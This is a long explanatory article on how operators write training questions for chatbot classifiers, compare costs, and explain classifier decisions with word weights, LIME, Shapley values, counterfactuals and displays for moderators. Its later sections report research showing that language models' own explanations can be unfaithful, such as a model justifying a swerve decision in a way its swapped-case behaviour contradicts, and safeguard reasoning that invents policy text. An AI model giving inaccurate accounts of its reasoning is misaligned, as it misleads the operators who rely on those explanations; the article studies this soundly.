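A new chatbot has no past questions to search, so somebody has to write example questions to train it. In *Towards Interactive Guidance for Writing Training Utterances for Conversational Agents*, Piorkowski, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) interviewed six professionals who do this work. Most had no background in machine learning and had learned by trial and error. One said that a new colleague needed three to six months to become useful.

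Made-up questions tend to reflect their writer's vocabulary. *Say What?* (Ostrand, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2024), the companion paper on the same experiment, gives an example that could easily affect the recruiter. An American may write only about a "pay raise", while job-seekers elsewhere ask about a "pay increase" or a "pay hike".

The experiment tested two kinds of help on 187 IBM employees, most of whom had little or no experience of training chatbots. Everyone first got only a list of tips and wrote at least ten customer questions about one bank-card topic, such as a stolen card. They then did the same for another topic with extra help. Of the 187, 94 got automatic feedback on repeated words, similar phrasing, filler words and length, and the other 93 could search about 100 sample questions written by colleagues.

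Piorkowski and colleagues combined the questions from each group and round, trained a classifier on each set, and tested the classifiers on questions from real bank customers.

| Training questions | Accuracy with tips only | Accuracy with extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback group | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Sample-question group | 88.1% | 92.5% |

A classifier trained on real customers' questions was 95.6% accurate, even though it had 441 examples and the others had about 950 each. The comparison somewhat favours this classifier because its training and test questions came from the same collection. Even so, the recruiter has good reason to replace invented questions with real ones once the chatbot is running. The other four classifiers each used questions from more than 90 people, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what one recruiter could achieve with ten.

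Ostrand and colleagues looked at the wording instead. With either kind of help, people repeated themselves less, and the ratio of different words to total words rose from 0.49 to 0.52. Questions also grew slightly longer, from 7.7 words to 8.1. Practice may explain some of this, because the round with extra help always came second. The researchers did not check whether the questions fitted their topics, or whether a working chatbot would have benefited.

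The accuracy figures are too close to decide between the two kinds of help, but people's experiences of them differed more. Feedback added about a minute and a half to a task that had taken five and a half minutes, and participants rated it as more mentally demanding than sample questions. Some found its warnings unhelpful, since it could flag the repetition of "card" in questions about bank cards. Of the 93 people with sample questions, 53 copied none of them. Many used them for ideas instead, although 11 felt that the samples made them less creative. For a recruiter with little time, sample questions look like the better choice because they take less effort.

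### Cost and records

Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared running costs in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. At January 2026 prices, running small trained neural networks cost about $5 to $33 per million texts, and prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $190 to $2,700. The trained networks were more accurate on news topics (94.6% against 91.4% for the best prompted model), and the prompted models were more accurate on film reviews (96.5% against 94.8%). But the trained networks learned from 25,000 to 560,000 labelled texts, and the costs exclude the labelling.

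A chatbot that receives 200 questions a day handles 73,000 a year, so even the most expensive prompt would cost the recruiter's company about $200 a year. On a platform with 500 million posts a day, the cheapest prompt would cost about $96,000 a day and the most expensive trained network about $16,500. Prices and models have changed since January, but the cost per text matters for a large platform and is probably negligible for the recruiter.

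Some operators also need an audit trail, a record that lets someone else work out why a text got its label. This is easiest with rules, because the rule and the matching phrase are enough to reproduce the decision. With a trained classifier, the company can keep a copy of each version and go back to an old one. Prompts are harder to audit. Valdes Gonzalez points out that the provider of an online language model can update it, after which the same prompt may produce different labels. The operator therefore has to record the model version as well as the prompt, and may later lose access to that version. Neumann and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are not stable enough for moderation, and that platforms need to add thorough evaluation and other controls.

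### Matching the method to the job

The teaching method also affects how much harmful content an operator has to read. In the 37-person experiment, participants read an average of 53 comments when writing prompts, compared with 127 when writing rules and 133 when labeling.

| The operator's situation | Where to start | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are vague | Labels | The operator can recognise the right label without having to define it. |
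| Preferences are definite | Prompts or rules | The operator can state them directly. |
| The topic is narrow, such as one event | Rules | A short list of words covers it and won't spread to other subjects. |
| The topic is general | Prompts | Nobody can list every relevant word in advance. |
| Others will audit the decisions | Rules, or a trained classifier with saved versions | The operator can reproduce old decisions. |
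| Millions of texts arrive every day | Rules or a trained classifier | Prompts cost many times more per text. |
| Reading harmful content is distressing | Prompts | The operator can build a filter after reading fewer comments. |

The recruiter knows what Salary means, the topic is general, and the chatbot gets few questions, so a prompt is a sensible start. A volunteer moderator who has to justify removals to a community may prefer rules, even if they miss more comments. If a situation matches several rows, the operator can combine methods. For example, rules can cover the few words that always justify removal, and a prompt can find other comments for a person to review.

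## Working out the reasons for one decision

A job-seeker asks the recruiter's chatbot, "How much do you pay an intern per month?", and the classifier labels the question Salary. To find out why, the recruiter can look at which words affected the label, which training questions were most similar, or which small edit would have changed the label. A prompted classifier can also write out its reasons. A program can calculate the reasons exactly for some classifiers but has to estimate them for the rest, and the recruiter can't tell whether an estimate is right just by looking at it.

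### Adding up the words

Naive Bayes learns by counting words. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, give the formula behind EluciDebug, which sorts messages into folders. It estimates how likely a word is under each label:

P(word | label) = (F + p) / (sum of F over all words + sum of p over all words)

F is the number of times the word appears in the label's training texts, and p is a smoothing term, usually 1. The classifier multiplies these probabilities together, so without smoothing, if "intern" had never appeared under Salary, its probability there would be zero and no question containing it could go to Salary.

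Suppose the recruiter's classifier uses only four words and has found them this often in a few past questions:

| | pay | intern | month | apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Internships | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 18 |

Adding 1 for each of the four words raises the totals to 18 and 22. "Pay" therefore has a probability of 9/18 under Salary and 3/22 under Internships, so it is 3.67 times as likely under Salary.

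| Word | Under Salary | Under Internships | Ratio in favour of Salary | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 9/18 | 3/22 | 3.67 | +1.30 |
| intern | 2/18 | 10/22 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| month | 5/18 | 5/22 | 1.22 | +0.20 |
| All three | | | 1.10 | +0.09 |

Both labels have the same number of training questions, so the odds start even. Multiplying the three unrounded ratios gives odds of 1.10 for Salary. The classifier therefore chooses Salary, with a probability of 1.10/(1 + 1.10), or 52%.

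Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum: 1.30 − 1.41 + 0.20 = 0.09. The three numbers account for the whole decision. Percentages don't add up like this. Deleting "pay" lowers the probability of Salary by 29 points here, from 52% to 23%, but in a question with much stronger evidence for Salary, deleting it might lower the probability by only a few points.

"Month" appears four times under each label, but it favours Salary because the Salary questions contain fewer counted words overall, so four is a larger share. Without "month", the sum would be −0.11 and the label would be Internships. Few recruiters would have guessed this, but it is a faithful explanation of the decision.

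The number of training questions can also affect which label the classifier chooses. If Internships had twice as many as Salary, the classifier would halve the 1.10, and the probability of Salary would fall to 35% even though the words were the same. EluciDebug therefore shows folder sizes as well as words. Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation sound if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A list of the ten strongest of 10,000 words is incomplete. To check for gaps, an interface can add up the numbers it displays and compare the total with the classifier's score. It can then show any difference on a line for "all other words".

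Logistic regression also adds up weights, so its explanations are just as exact, but the weights are harder to trace. The recruiter can check a naive Bayes weight by counting how often the word appears under each label. Logistic regression sets all its weights together, so the weight for "pay" also depends on the words that tend to appear with it. But if "per" were also a feature and nearly always came before "month", naive Bayes would count almost the same evidence twice, while logistic regression could divide one weight between the two words.

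### Deleting words at random

A neural network has no word weights to add up, but a program can still change the question and see how the score responds. This is a black-box method, because it needs only the classifier's output. The best-known example is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the standard program handles text:

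1. It makes 5,000 copies of the text and deletes words at random from each. It first picks how many different words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the label it is explaining.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how much of the original is left. For the nine-word question about interns' pay, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.97, a copy with four missing 0.60, and a copy with eight missing 0.03.
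4. It fits a linear model, which has one number for each word, so that adding up the numbers for the words in a copy predicts the recorded probability as closely as possible. Copies with more weight count for more in the fit.
5. It shows the words with the largest numbers, positive or negative.

If the recruiter ran LIME on the naive Bayes classifier, LIME would record a probability of 82% for a copy missing only "intern", 23% for one missing only "pay" and 47% for one missing only "month". Its fitted numbers would be about 0.3 for "pay", −0.3 for "intern" and slightly above zero for "month", close to the exact explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough copies, LIME roughly recovers the weights of any classifier that adds them up.

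LIME can expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the posts' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on posts from other sources.

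The explanation is only as accurate as the linear fit, which cannot capture the combined effect of words such as "never fails". LIME can measure the error by comparing the fitted sums with the recorded probabilities, and an interface could warn the operator when they differ a lot.

The explanation also depends on the width used in step 3, which controls how quickly the weights fall as more words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau found no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the label at one width and in favour of it at another.

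The explanations also vary by chance, because the deletions are random. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that even the top three features changed order across 100 runs on one unchanged input. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the explanations with those from the usual 5,000. On average, the explanations were 82% and 84% similar for two collections of texts, but only 71.5% similar for film reviews. Longer texts need more copies because they have more words to delete.

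*Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) is more favourable to LIME. Its simulation of sentences with 20 to 40 words suggests that the linear fit does not greatly magnify small errors. However, the simulation tests the arithmetic in step 4, and different random deletions in step 1 can still produce different explanations.

Rewording can have a similar effect. In a description of symptoms, Burger and colleagues replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted illness stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh. They searched for the edits that would change the explanation most, so ordinary rewording should usually change it less.

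An interface can run LIME several times and show only the words that rank near the top every time. Reusing the same random deletions for each run would only hide the instability from the operator.

### Dividing the credit between words

Suppose a question contains both "salary" and "wage", and either word is enough for the classifier to choose Salary. Deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so a test that deletes one word at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by adding the words in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. Whichever of the two words is added first makes the change, and each comes first in half of the orders, so they get equal scores.

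Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula for the value of word i in a text of M words:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

S is a set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, and f is the classifier's score when only those words are present. The factorials make the weighted average equal to the average over all orders.

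In the recruiter's example, the probability of Salary is 50% with none of the three counted words present. Adding "pay" first raises it by 29 points, to 79%. Adding "pay" after "intern" alone raises it from 20% to 47%, which is 28 points before rounding. The increase is 27 points when "pay" is added after "month" alone and 29 when it is added last. Averaged over all six orders, "pay" raises the probability by 28 points, "intern" lowers it by 30 and "month" raises it by 4. These add up to 2 points, the difference between the 50% with none of the words and the 52% with all three.

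Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The values add up to the classifier's output, a word missing from the text gets a value of zero, and a word's value never falls if the classifier changes so that the word contributes more. LIME's values may lack the first or third property.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Nine words have 512 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. A shortcut gives the exact values for classifiers that add up weights, but for other classifiers a program has to estimate them from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but chooses the weights in step 3 so that the result approaches the Shapley values.

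*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) timed Kernel SHAP on decision models, a kind of language model, available since September 2026, that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Explaining one decision using 512 altered versions of the text took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster decision models. It took about 15 seconds on an ordinary language model that produced a single token, and 4 to 41 minutes when that model had to write out its answers. A moderator with only a few seconds for each post could use only the explanations from the faster decision models.

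Sampling makes Kernel SHAP unstable as well. For ten texts, Delaunay compared the ranking of the words after 512 samples with the ranking after 1,024. The correlation was 0.81 to 0.84 for Kernel SHAP and 0.78 to 0.79 for LIME, where 1 means the same ranking. LIME remains popular partly because it is faster than exact Shapley values, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026).

A program with access to the network's inner workings can work faster by calculating a gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often consider gradients more faithful than attention, the weights a network uses when it combines words, because gradients measure the model's sensitivity directly. But if the classifier is almost certain, small changes hardly affect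 the score, so even an important word can have a tiny gradient.

A variant called integrated gradients reduces this problem. It starts from a neutral input, such as a row of blanks, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up the gradients along the way. The total should equal the difference in score between the blanks and the text, so an interface can check the calculation. The result still depends on the choice of neutral input, and the intermediate steps don't correspond to any sentence. Companies that offer language models online generally don't give customers the access needed to compute gradients.

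### Checking which words really mattered

The usual test of an attribution is to delete the words it ranks highest and see how far the score falls. A method fails if the score falls no further than it does when random words are deleted. Delaunay ran this test on sentence pairs like those in Feng and colleagues' study, where the model judged how the second sentence related to the first. Deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the chosen answer by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.59 for words ranked by deleting them one at a time and 0.20 for words chosen at random.

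People had also highlighted the words in these sentences that they considered important. Deleting one word at a time matched their choices best, at 59.1%, compared with 57.5% for LIME and 56.5% for Kernel SHAP. The differences are small, but deletion was also the least faithful of the three methods, so an operator who chose a method by how sensible its highlights looked could easily choose the wrong one.

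The deletion test can produce sentences nobody would write, so Delaunay also ran a test where the right answer was known in advance. The models received notes about patients who did not need urgent care, with an added rule to label a note "immediate" if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". A faithful attribution should rank the code words highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, in cases where the model had followed the rule.

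| Rule for the label "immediate" | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three code words | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two code words | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With three interchangeable code words, LIME did little better than a random ranking, which got 41%. There were only 22 to 28 cases for each rule, but the pattern is expected, because deleting a single word has no effect while another sufficient word remains. Comments and job-seekers' questions often contain this kind of repetition. An abusive comment may contain three insults, any of which would be enough to get it removed.

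Deleting one word at a time is still useful when a decision has a single cause. *XAI-Units* (2025) tested five attribution methods on language models fine-tuned to respond to a trigger. Deleting single features and estimating Shapley values worked best, but the Shapley estimates took about ten times as long. An interface could delete single words first and estimate Shapley values only when no deletion changes the output much.

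When two code words have equal effects, even perfect Shapley values can't show whether the rule needs both words or only one, because the words share the credit equally in either case. To find out, the operator has to delete each word separately and then both together.

### Showing similar training examples

An interface can show training texts that resemble the new one instead of scoring words. It turns every text into an embedding, measures the distance from the new text to each training text, and displays the nearest few with their labels. The recruiter might see three past questions about pay, all labelled Salary.

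A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new text the most common label among the closest training texts, so those texts are a faithful explanation of its decision. Other classifiers don't look up individual training texts when they choose a label, so for them the nearest examples are only a plausible guess at the reason.

One can test the guess by removing an example, retraining the classifier and checking whether the label changes. Suppose the recruiter's training questions under Salary include "What is the pay per month?" and "Does an intern get pay?" Both resemble "How much do you pay an intern per month?" If the classes are still treated as equal in size, removing the question about monthly pay only changes the probability of Salary from 52.3% to 52.6%. Removing the question about interns lowers it to 41% and changes the label, because that was the only Salary question containing "intern".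 An interface that displayed only the question about monthly pay would therefore omit the example whose removal changes the label.

Retraining naive Bayes takes an instant, but retraining a large neural network for each example would take far too long. If a prompted classifier has examples in its prompt, the recruiter can delete one and run the prompt again. This cannot show the influence of the model's original training data, which the recruiter never sees.

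A person can also start from a word by selecting it in EluciDebug, which has a panel showing the messages that contain it. With naive Bayes, these messages are the evidence for the word's weight, which comes from counting them. A recruiter who wonders why "month" favours Salary could open the eight questions used to calculate its weight.

Similar examples can also reveal wrong labels. If two almost identical questions have different labels, one of the labels may be a mistake, or the categories may overlap. This is useful to know even when neither question caused the decision.

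### Finding the smallest edit that changes the label

A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the text that gets a different label. The edit should be as small as possible, because rewriting the whole question would change the label without explaining anything. Removing "per month" from the recruiter's question lowers the probability of Salary to 47%, and the classifier labels the edited question, "How much do you pay an intern?", as Internships.

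The word weights put "month" last in importance, but the edit makes it look decisive. Both explanations are faithful. "Pay" and "intern" had much larger effects, but they nearly cancelled out, so "month" was enough to decide the label. The edit shows the recruiter how small a change would alter the label, and the weights show how the evidence was divided. Several small edits may work. Deleting "pay" also changes the label, so an interface that shows only one edit may suggest that there is only one reason.

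A program can search for an edit that changes the label by trying replacements and running the classifier after each one, or a language model can write one. Either way, the edit can be checked by running the classifier on the edited text. If the label doesn't change, the explanation is wrong and the interface should not show it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can show what would have changed their own decisions. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families labelled film reviews and sentence pairs. Each model then tried to change the text just enough to get a different label, and labelled the result. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. These models are now old, and the best current ones would probably succeed more often.

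When the researchers asked the models to identify the important words before changing them, the edits were smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but they changed the label less often. An operator who saw only the edited texts would have preferred these less faithful edits. In most settings, models did best when they wrote the edit in the same conversation as the original decision.

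### Asking about each criterion separately

A prompted classifier can give a verdict on each written criterion as well as a label. The recruiter might have the model answer three separate questions, which are whether the writer asks how much a job pays, whether they ask about bonuses, and whether they ask how to apply. A line of ordinary code then chooses Salary if either of the first two answers is yes. The recruiter can see exactly which criterion led to the label, but not why the model answered yes.

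Asking all the questions in one request saves time and money, but the answers can influence each other. Delaunay asked decision models a multiple-choice question and a yes-or-no question about the same text, first separately and then together. In the smallest model, asking both together changed 11.7% of the yes-or-no answers. On the sentence pairs, the accuracy of those answers fell from 92% to 83%. A larger version of the same model changed only 0.1% of its answers. But a model from another company, more than twice as large as that version, changed 15.2% of its multiple-choice answers.

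The order of the questions made a big difference. On a smaller set of texts, the smallest model changed 22.4% of its answers to the yes-or-no question when that question came second, but only 0.9% when it came first. Adding an unrelated question, such as whether the text was in English, had little effect. An interface can check for this problem by asking about each criterion separately for a sample of texts and comparing the verdicts.

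If repeated runs give different labels, that suggests the text is borderline or the criterion is vague. Identical answers are weaker evidence, because a model may always give the same output for the same request. The decision models in Delaunay's tests did this, so repeating a request added no information. A better test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the possible labels are listed. Reordering them changed 11.1% of the smallest model's choices, 2.9% for a larger model in the same family, and less than 1% for two models that were larger still.

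Four of the five decision models calculate their reported confidence from how widely the probabilities are spread across the labels, so it may differ from the probability that the model gives its chosen label. In one case, the top label had a probability of 89.6%, but the model reported a confidence of 63.2%.

### Reading the model's own reasons

Some language models are designed to apply a written policy and show their reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download. The company Mozilla.ai explains in *gpt-oss-safeguard* how its software runs them. The software gives the model the policy as the system message, the standing instructions that come before the text to be classified. The model then writes its reasoning and ends with the word VIOLATION or SAFE. A moderator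 who disagrees with the verdict can read the reasoning and may find the sentence of the policy that the model misapplied.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for platforms with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where explanations matter more than speed. Its technical report adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that the models may be too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which texts its own, similar model should examine.

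When OpenAI gave the larger model several policies at once, it got 46.3% of the texts completely right. This score understates its accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong verdict made the whole answer count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would score about the same. GPT-5, a much larger model, scored 43.2%.

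OpenAI also warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy the model is supposed to apply. An interface can catch some of this automatically by searching the policy for any rule the reasoning quotes and flagging the explanation if the rule isn't there. A correct quotation does not prove that the rule caused the verdict, but the moderator can test whether it did by removing the rule from a copy of the policy and running the text again.

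Researchers disagree about how far to trust such reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model produces an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its decision. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation can make the model's predictions worse. An interface should therefore ask for the decision and the explanation in the same prompt. If it asks for reasons only when the operator clicks "Why?", the explanation may apply to a slightly different classifier from the one that made the decision.

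*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of a decision helps predict what the model will do with a similar input, as a faithful explanation should. The researchers asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted the decision on a second case that differed in one or two details, both with and without the explanation.

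The measure was the share of wrong predictions that the explanations corrected:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behaviour. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those written by other models that had reached the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that is not available to an outsider, and it is the best evidence against the argument in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

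But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An operator who saw only the first decision would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not clearly better, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

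The results may not carry over fully to text classifiers. The cases were table records written as sentences, so it was easy to change one detail without changing the rest. The predictors were language models too, and people might find the same explanations more or less useful.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared language models' explanations of text labels with the evidence that simple word-weight classifiers found in the same texts. The explanations differed systematically between right and wrong labels. An interface might use this comparison to choose which decisions a person should check first. A mismatch would not prove that the explanation misstates the language model's reasons, because the model may have used evidence that a word-weight classifier cannot represent.

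The recruiter can run a small version of Mayne and colleagues' test by hand. Suppose the model's explanation for putting "How much do you pay an intern per month?" under Salary is that the question is about an amount of money. If that is the whole reason, the model should also put "How much does intern housing cost per month?" under Salary. If it chooses Internships instead, the explanation is incomplete, and the recruiter can try more questions to find out what is missing.

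## Presenting the reasons to an operator

In "How much do you pay an intern per month?", the recruiter's classifier scores "pay" at 1.30, "intern" at −1.41 and "month" at 0.20. An interface can show these scores as coloured words or as bars. It can also mark phrases with their role in the decision, explain the label in a sentence, or let the recruiter ask questions. People can misread any of these displays, even when its contents are correct.

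### Coloured words

The usual display puts a coloured box behind each word, with darker boxes for words that mattered more. The reader has to judge the shade and ignore everything else about the word, such as its length and meaning.

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can tell from a word's shading how important it was to a model. Fifty crowdworkers saw the same 150 sentences from English reviews, with words in different shades of red. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The shades were random and differed from person to person, so the researchers could use the 7,500 ratings to separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word and the sentence.

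Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a bigger box. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words, which suggests that people were partly rating how much the word would have mattered to them. One person gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason why a full stop would be important. An operator who reasons like this will overlook the faults that colours are good at exposing, such as a classifier that relies on the word "Posting" to recognise posts about atheism.

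People also judged shades against each other, so a word seemed less important if other words in the sentence were darker. Some treated very pale colour as no colour. One person assumed that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname in a pale box.

The distortions also occur in German. In a second experiment, 25 German speakers rated words in a fact-checking task, and word length, sentence length and the order of the sentences affected their ratings too. Capital letters, a word's position and its grammatical role also affected the ratings.

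A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar experiment with 100 people and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. A dark word made the one beside it seem less important when the two did not form a phrase. In a phrase such as "New York", a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important.

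The word on the left caused that reversal when the shades were random. When the shades showed real Shapley estimates, the word on the right caused it, and only for some shades. Designers therefore can't correct for neighbouring words with a simple rule. Colouring a common phrase as one unit would avoid the problem within the phrase, but the interface would need a score for the whole phrase.

### Bar charts

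Bars can replace colouring in the text. In a third experiment by Schuff and colleagues, 60 people each rated words in three displays, one of which had a bar for each word. The bars were all the same width, so long words took up no more of the display than short ones, and word length no longer affected the ratings.

Most of the other effects remained. The researchers had expected bars to stop people from judging words against each other, because a bar has a visible minimum and maximum, but people still did it. They also gave lower ratings overall when they saw bars.

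The other new display kept the colours but adjusted them. A program predicted how people would misjudge each word, then darkened the words they would underrate and lightened the ones they would overrate. This stopped ratings from gradually rising during the experiment, but it replaced the old effect of word length with a different word-length effect.

All these experiments used a single colour or bar for importance, without showing which label a word favoured. The recruiter has to weigh "pay" against "intern", so the display needs a second colour, or bars that point in opposite directions. The ratings don't measure how well people read opposing evidence. Bars are probably the safer choice for a nine-word question, although the reader has to look back and forth between the chart and the text, which gets tiring with a long post.

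### Tagged phrases

Colours and bars show how much a word mattered but not why. A tag names the role a phrase plays under a written policy. For example, a policy might ban dehumanising comparisons aimed at people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or ethnic origin. In "Immigrants are parasites", an interface can tag "immigrants" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison but no protected characteristic, so it doesn't break this policy. The operator has to learn what the tags mean and check that each phrase plays the role given.

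Calabrese and colleagues tested such tags on the 25 Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, of which 800 appeared alone, 800 with the text of the policy rule they had supposedly broken, and 800 with tagged phrases. Both the order of the three displays and the posts shown in each varied between moderators.

The tags saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. At that rate, a moderator would save about 22 minutes on 1,000 posts, which take about five hours without tags. The policy text did not save time. It was the same for every post that broke a given rule, and the moderators already knew the rules.

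| Compared with the post alone | Policy text | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became clearly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no clear change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became clearly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who used the explanation consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Moderators who looked at it only when in doubt | 20 | 8 |
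| Moderators who ignored it | 3 | 2 |

Twenty-one of the 25 moderators preferred the tags, but only nine became clearly faster with them. Nine moderators started with the tags, including all three who slowed down, though two others in that group still became clearly faster. About half of the moderators found the posts unlike the ones they usually saw, so some of the slowness may have come from getting used to the posts.

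Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy, even on posts with wrong tags. This is reassuring, but accuracy was measured against crowdworkers' labels, while platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard. A moderator who disagreed with the crowdworkers may have been right.

The most important limitation is that no model produced the tags. They came from a dataset of posts tagged by people, and the researchers added errors to imitate a model. Eighty per cent of the posts broke the policy and had the dataset's own tags. Another 10% broke the policy but had wrong tags, and the last 10% were harmless but had tags that made them look like violations. The researchers edited the errors by hand to make them less obvious. They chose this method because they wanted to measure the value of good explanations, and the best model then available scored an F1 of only 53% on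 the tags. Even so, some moderators complained about inaccurate tags, and some still had to read the whole post for context.

### How well models produce tags

Models have improved since then. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, trained two language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on posts from the same dataset. F1 for the individual parts of the tagging rose to about 70%, but the models tagged only 22% to 26% of the posts exactly as people had. This measure is strict because the dataset often marks only one problem in a post that has several, so a correct tag can count as an error. Still, the exact-match rate is far below the 80% that the moderators saw.

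The models did much worse on unfamiliar combinations. A model trained to tag threats recognised "should be shot" in a direct insult but missed it in a post about what other people believed. On a test of new combinations of groups and expressions, F1 fell to 23%. Replacing three-quarters of the training posts with synthetic ones, in which each expression appeared equally often with every group, raised F1 to 45%, but it also made the models more likely to tag phrases in harmless posts. The test posts were synthetic too, and about three in ten did not properly match their intended tags, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%.

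Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Implicit hate, which uses no openly hateful words, may remain difficult because it gives a tag less to point to. *ParsHate* (2026) reports on a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that marked the hateful parts of Persian posts. The model's F1 was 58% for explicit hate and 14% for implicit hate. With explicit hate, it usually found the right area but marked too much or too little of it.

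It also matters whether the tags determine the label. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues' models only tagged phrases, and fixed rules then chose the label from the tags. The tags therefore faithfully explained the label, and performance was only about two percentage points lower than when models chose the label directly. If a separate model adds the tags after the classifier has chosen a label, they may look right without reflecting why the classifier chose it.

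Comparing tags with people's own markings does not reveal this difference. In *ToxiTrace* (2026), large language models and a smaller, specially trained model matched human markings of toxic Chinese text much better than LIME or integrated gradients did, but this shows only that their markings were more plausible.

People's markings are also an imperfect standard. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with skilled human annotators on tasks such as marking propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with the annotators but made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers.

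### Sentences

A written explanation needs no legend and can describe how words combine, but the reader has to decide whether to believe it. The policy text on the moderators' screens described only the rule, whereas a language model can write about the specific post. Recent studies suggest that such explanations help most when they give the reader points to weigh.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network. Participants had to choose the section of the law that each post broke, which resembles choosing between closely related labels. A third saw an assistant's suggestion of one section, with a short reason. Another third saw its arguments for and against several sections, with none selected in advance, and the rest had no help. Everyone with help saw one illegal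 post for which the assistant was right and another for which the researchers had made it wrong.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the assistant was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choices when the assistant was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the assistant was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. If it is real, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices overall only when the assistant is wrong less than about one time in seven. Arguments for and against helped most when the wrong suggestion was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. The recruiter is also most likely to meet mistakes of this kind, between closely related labels.

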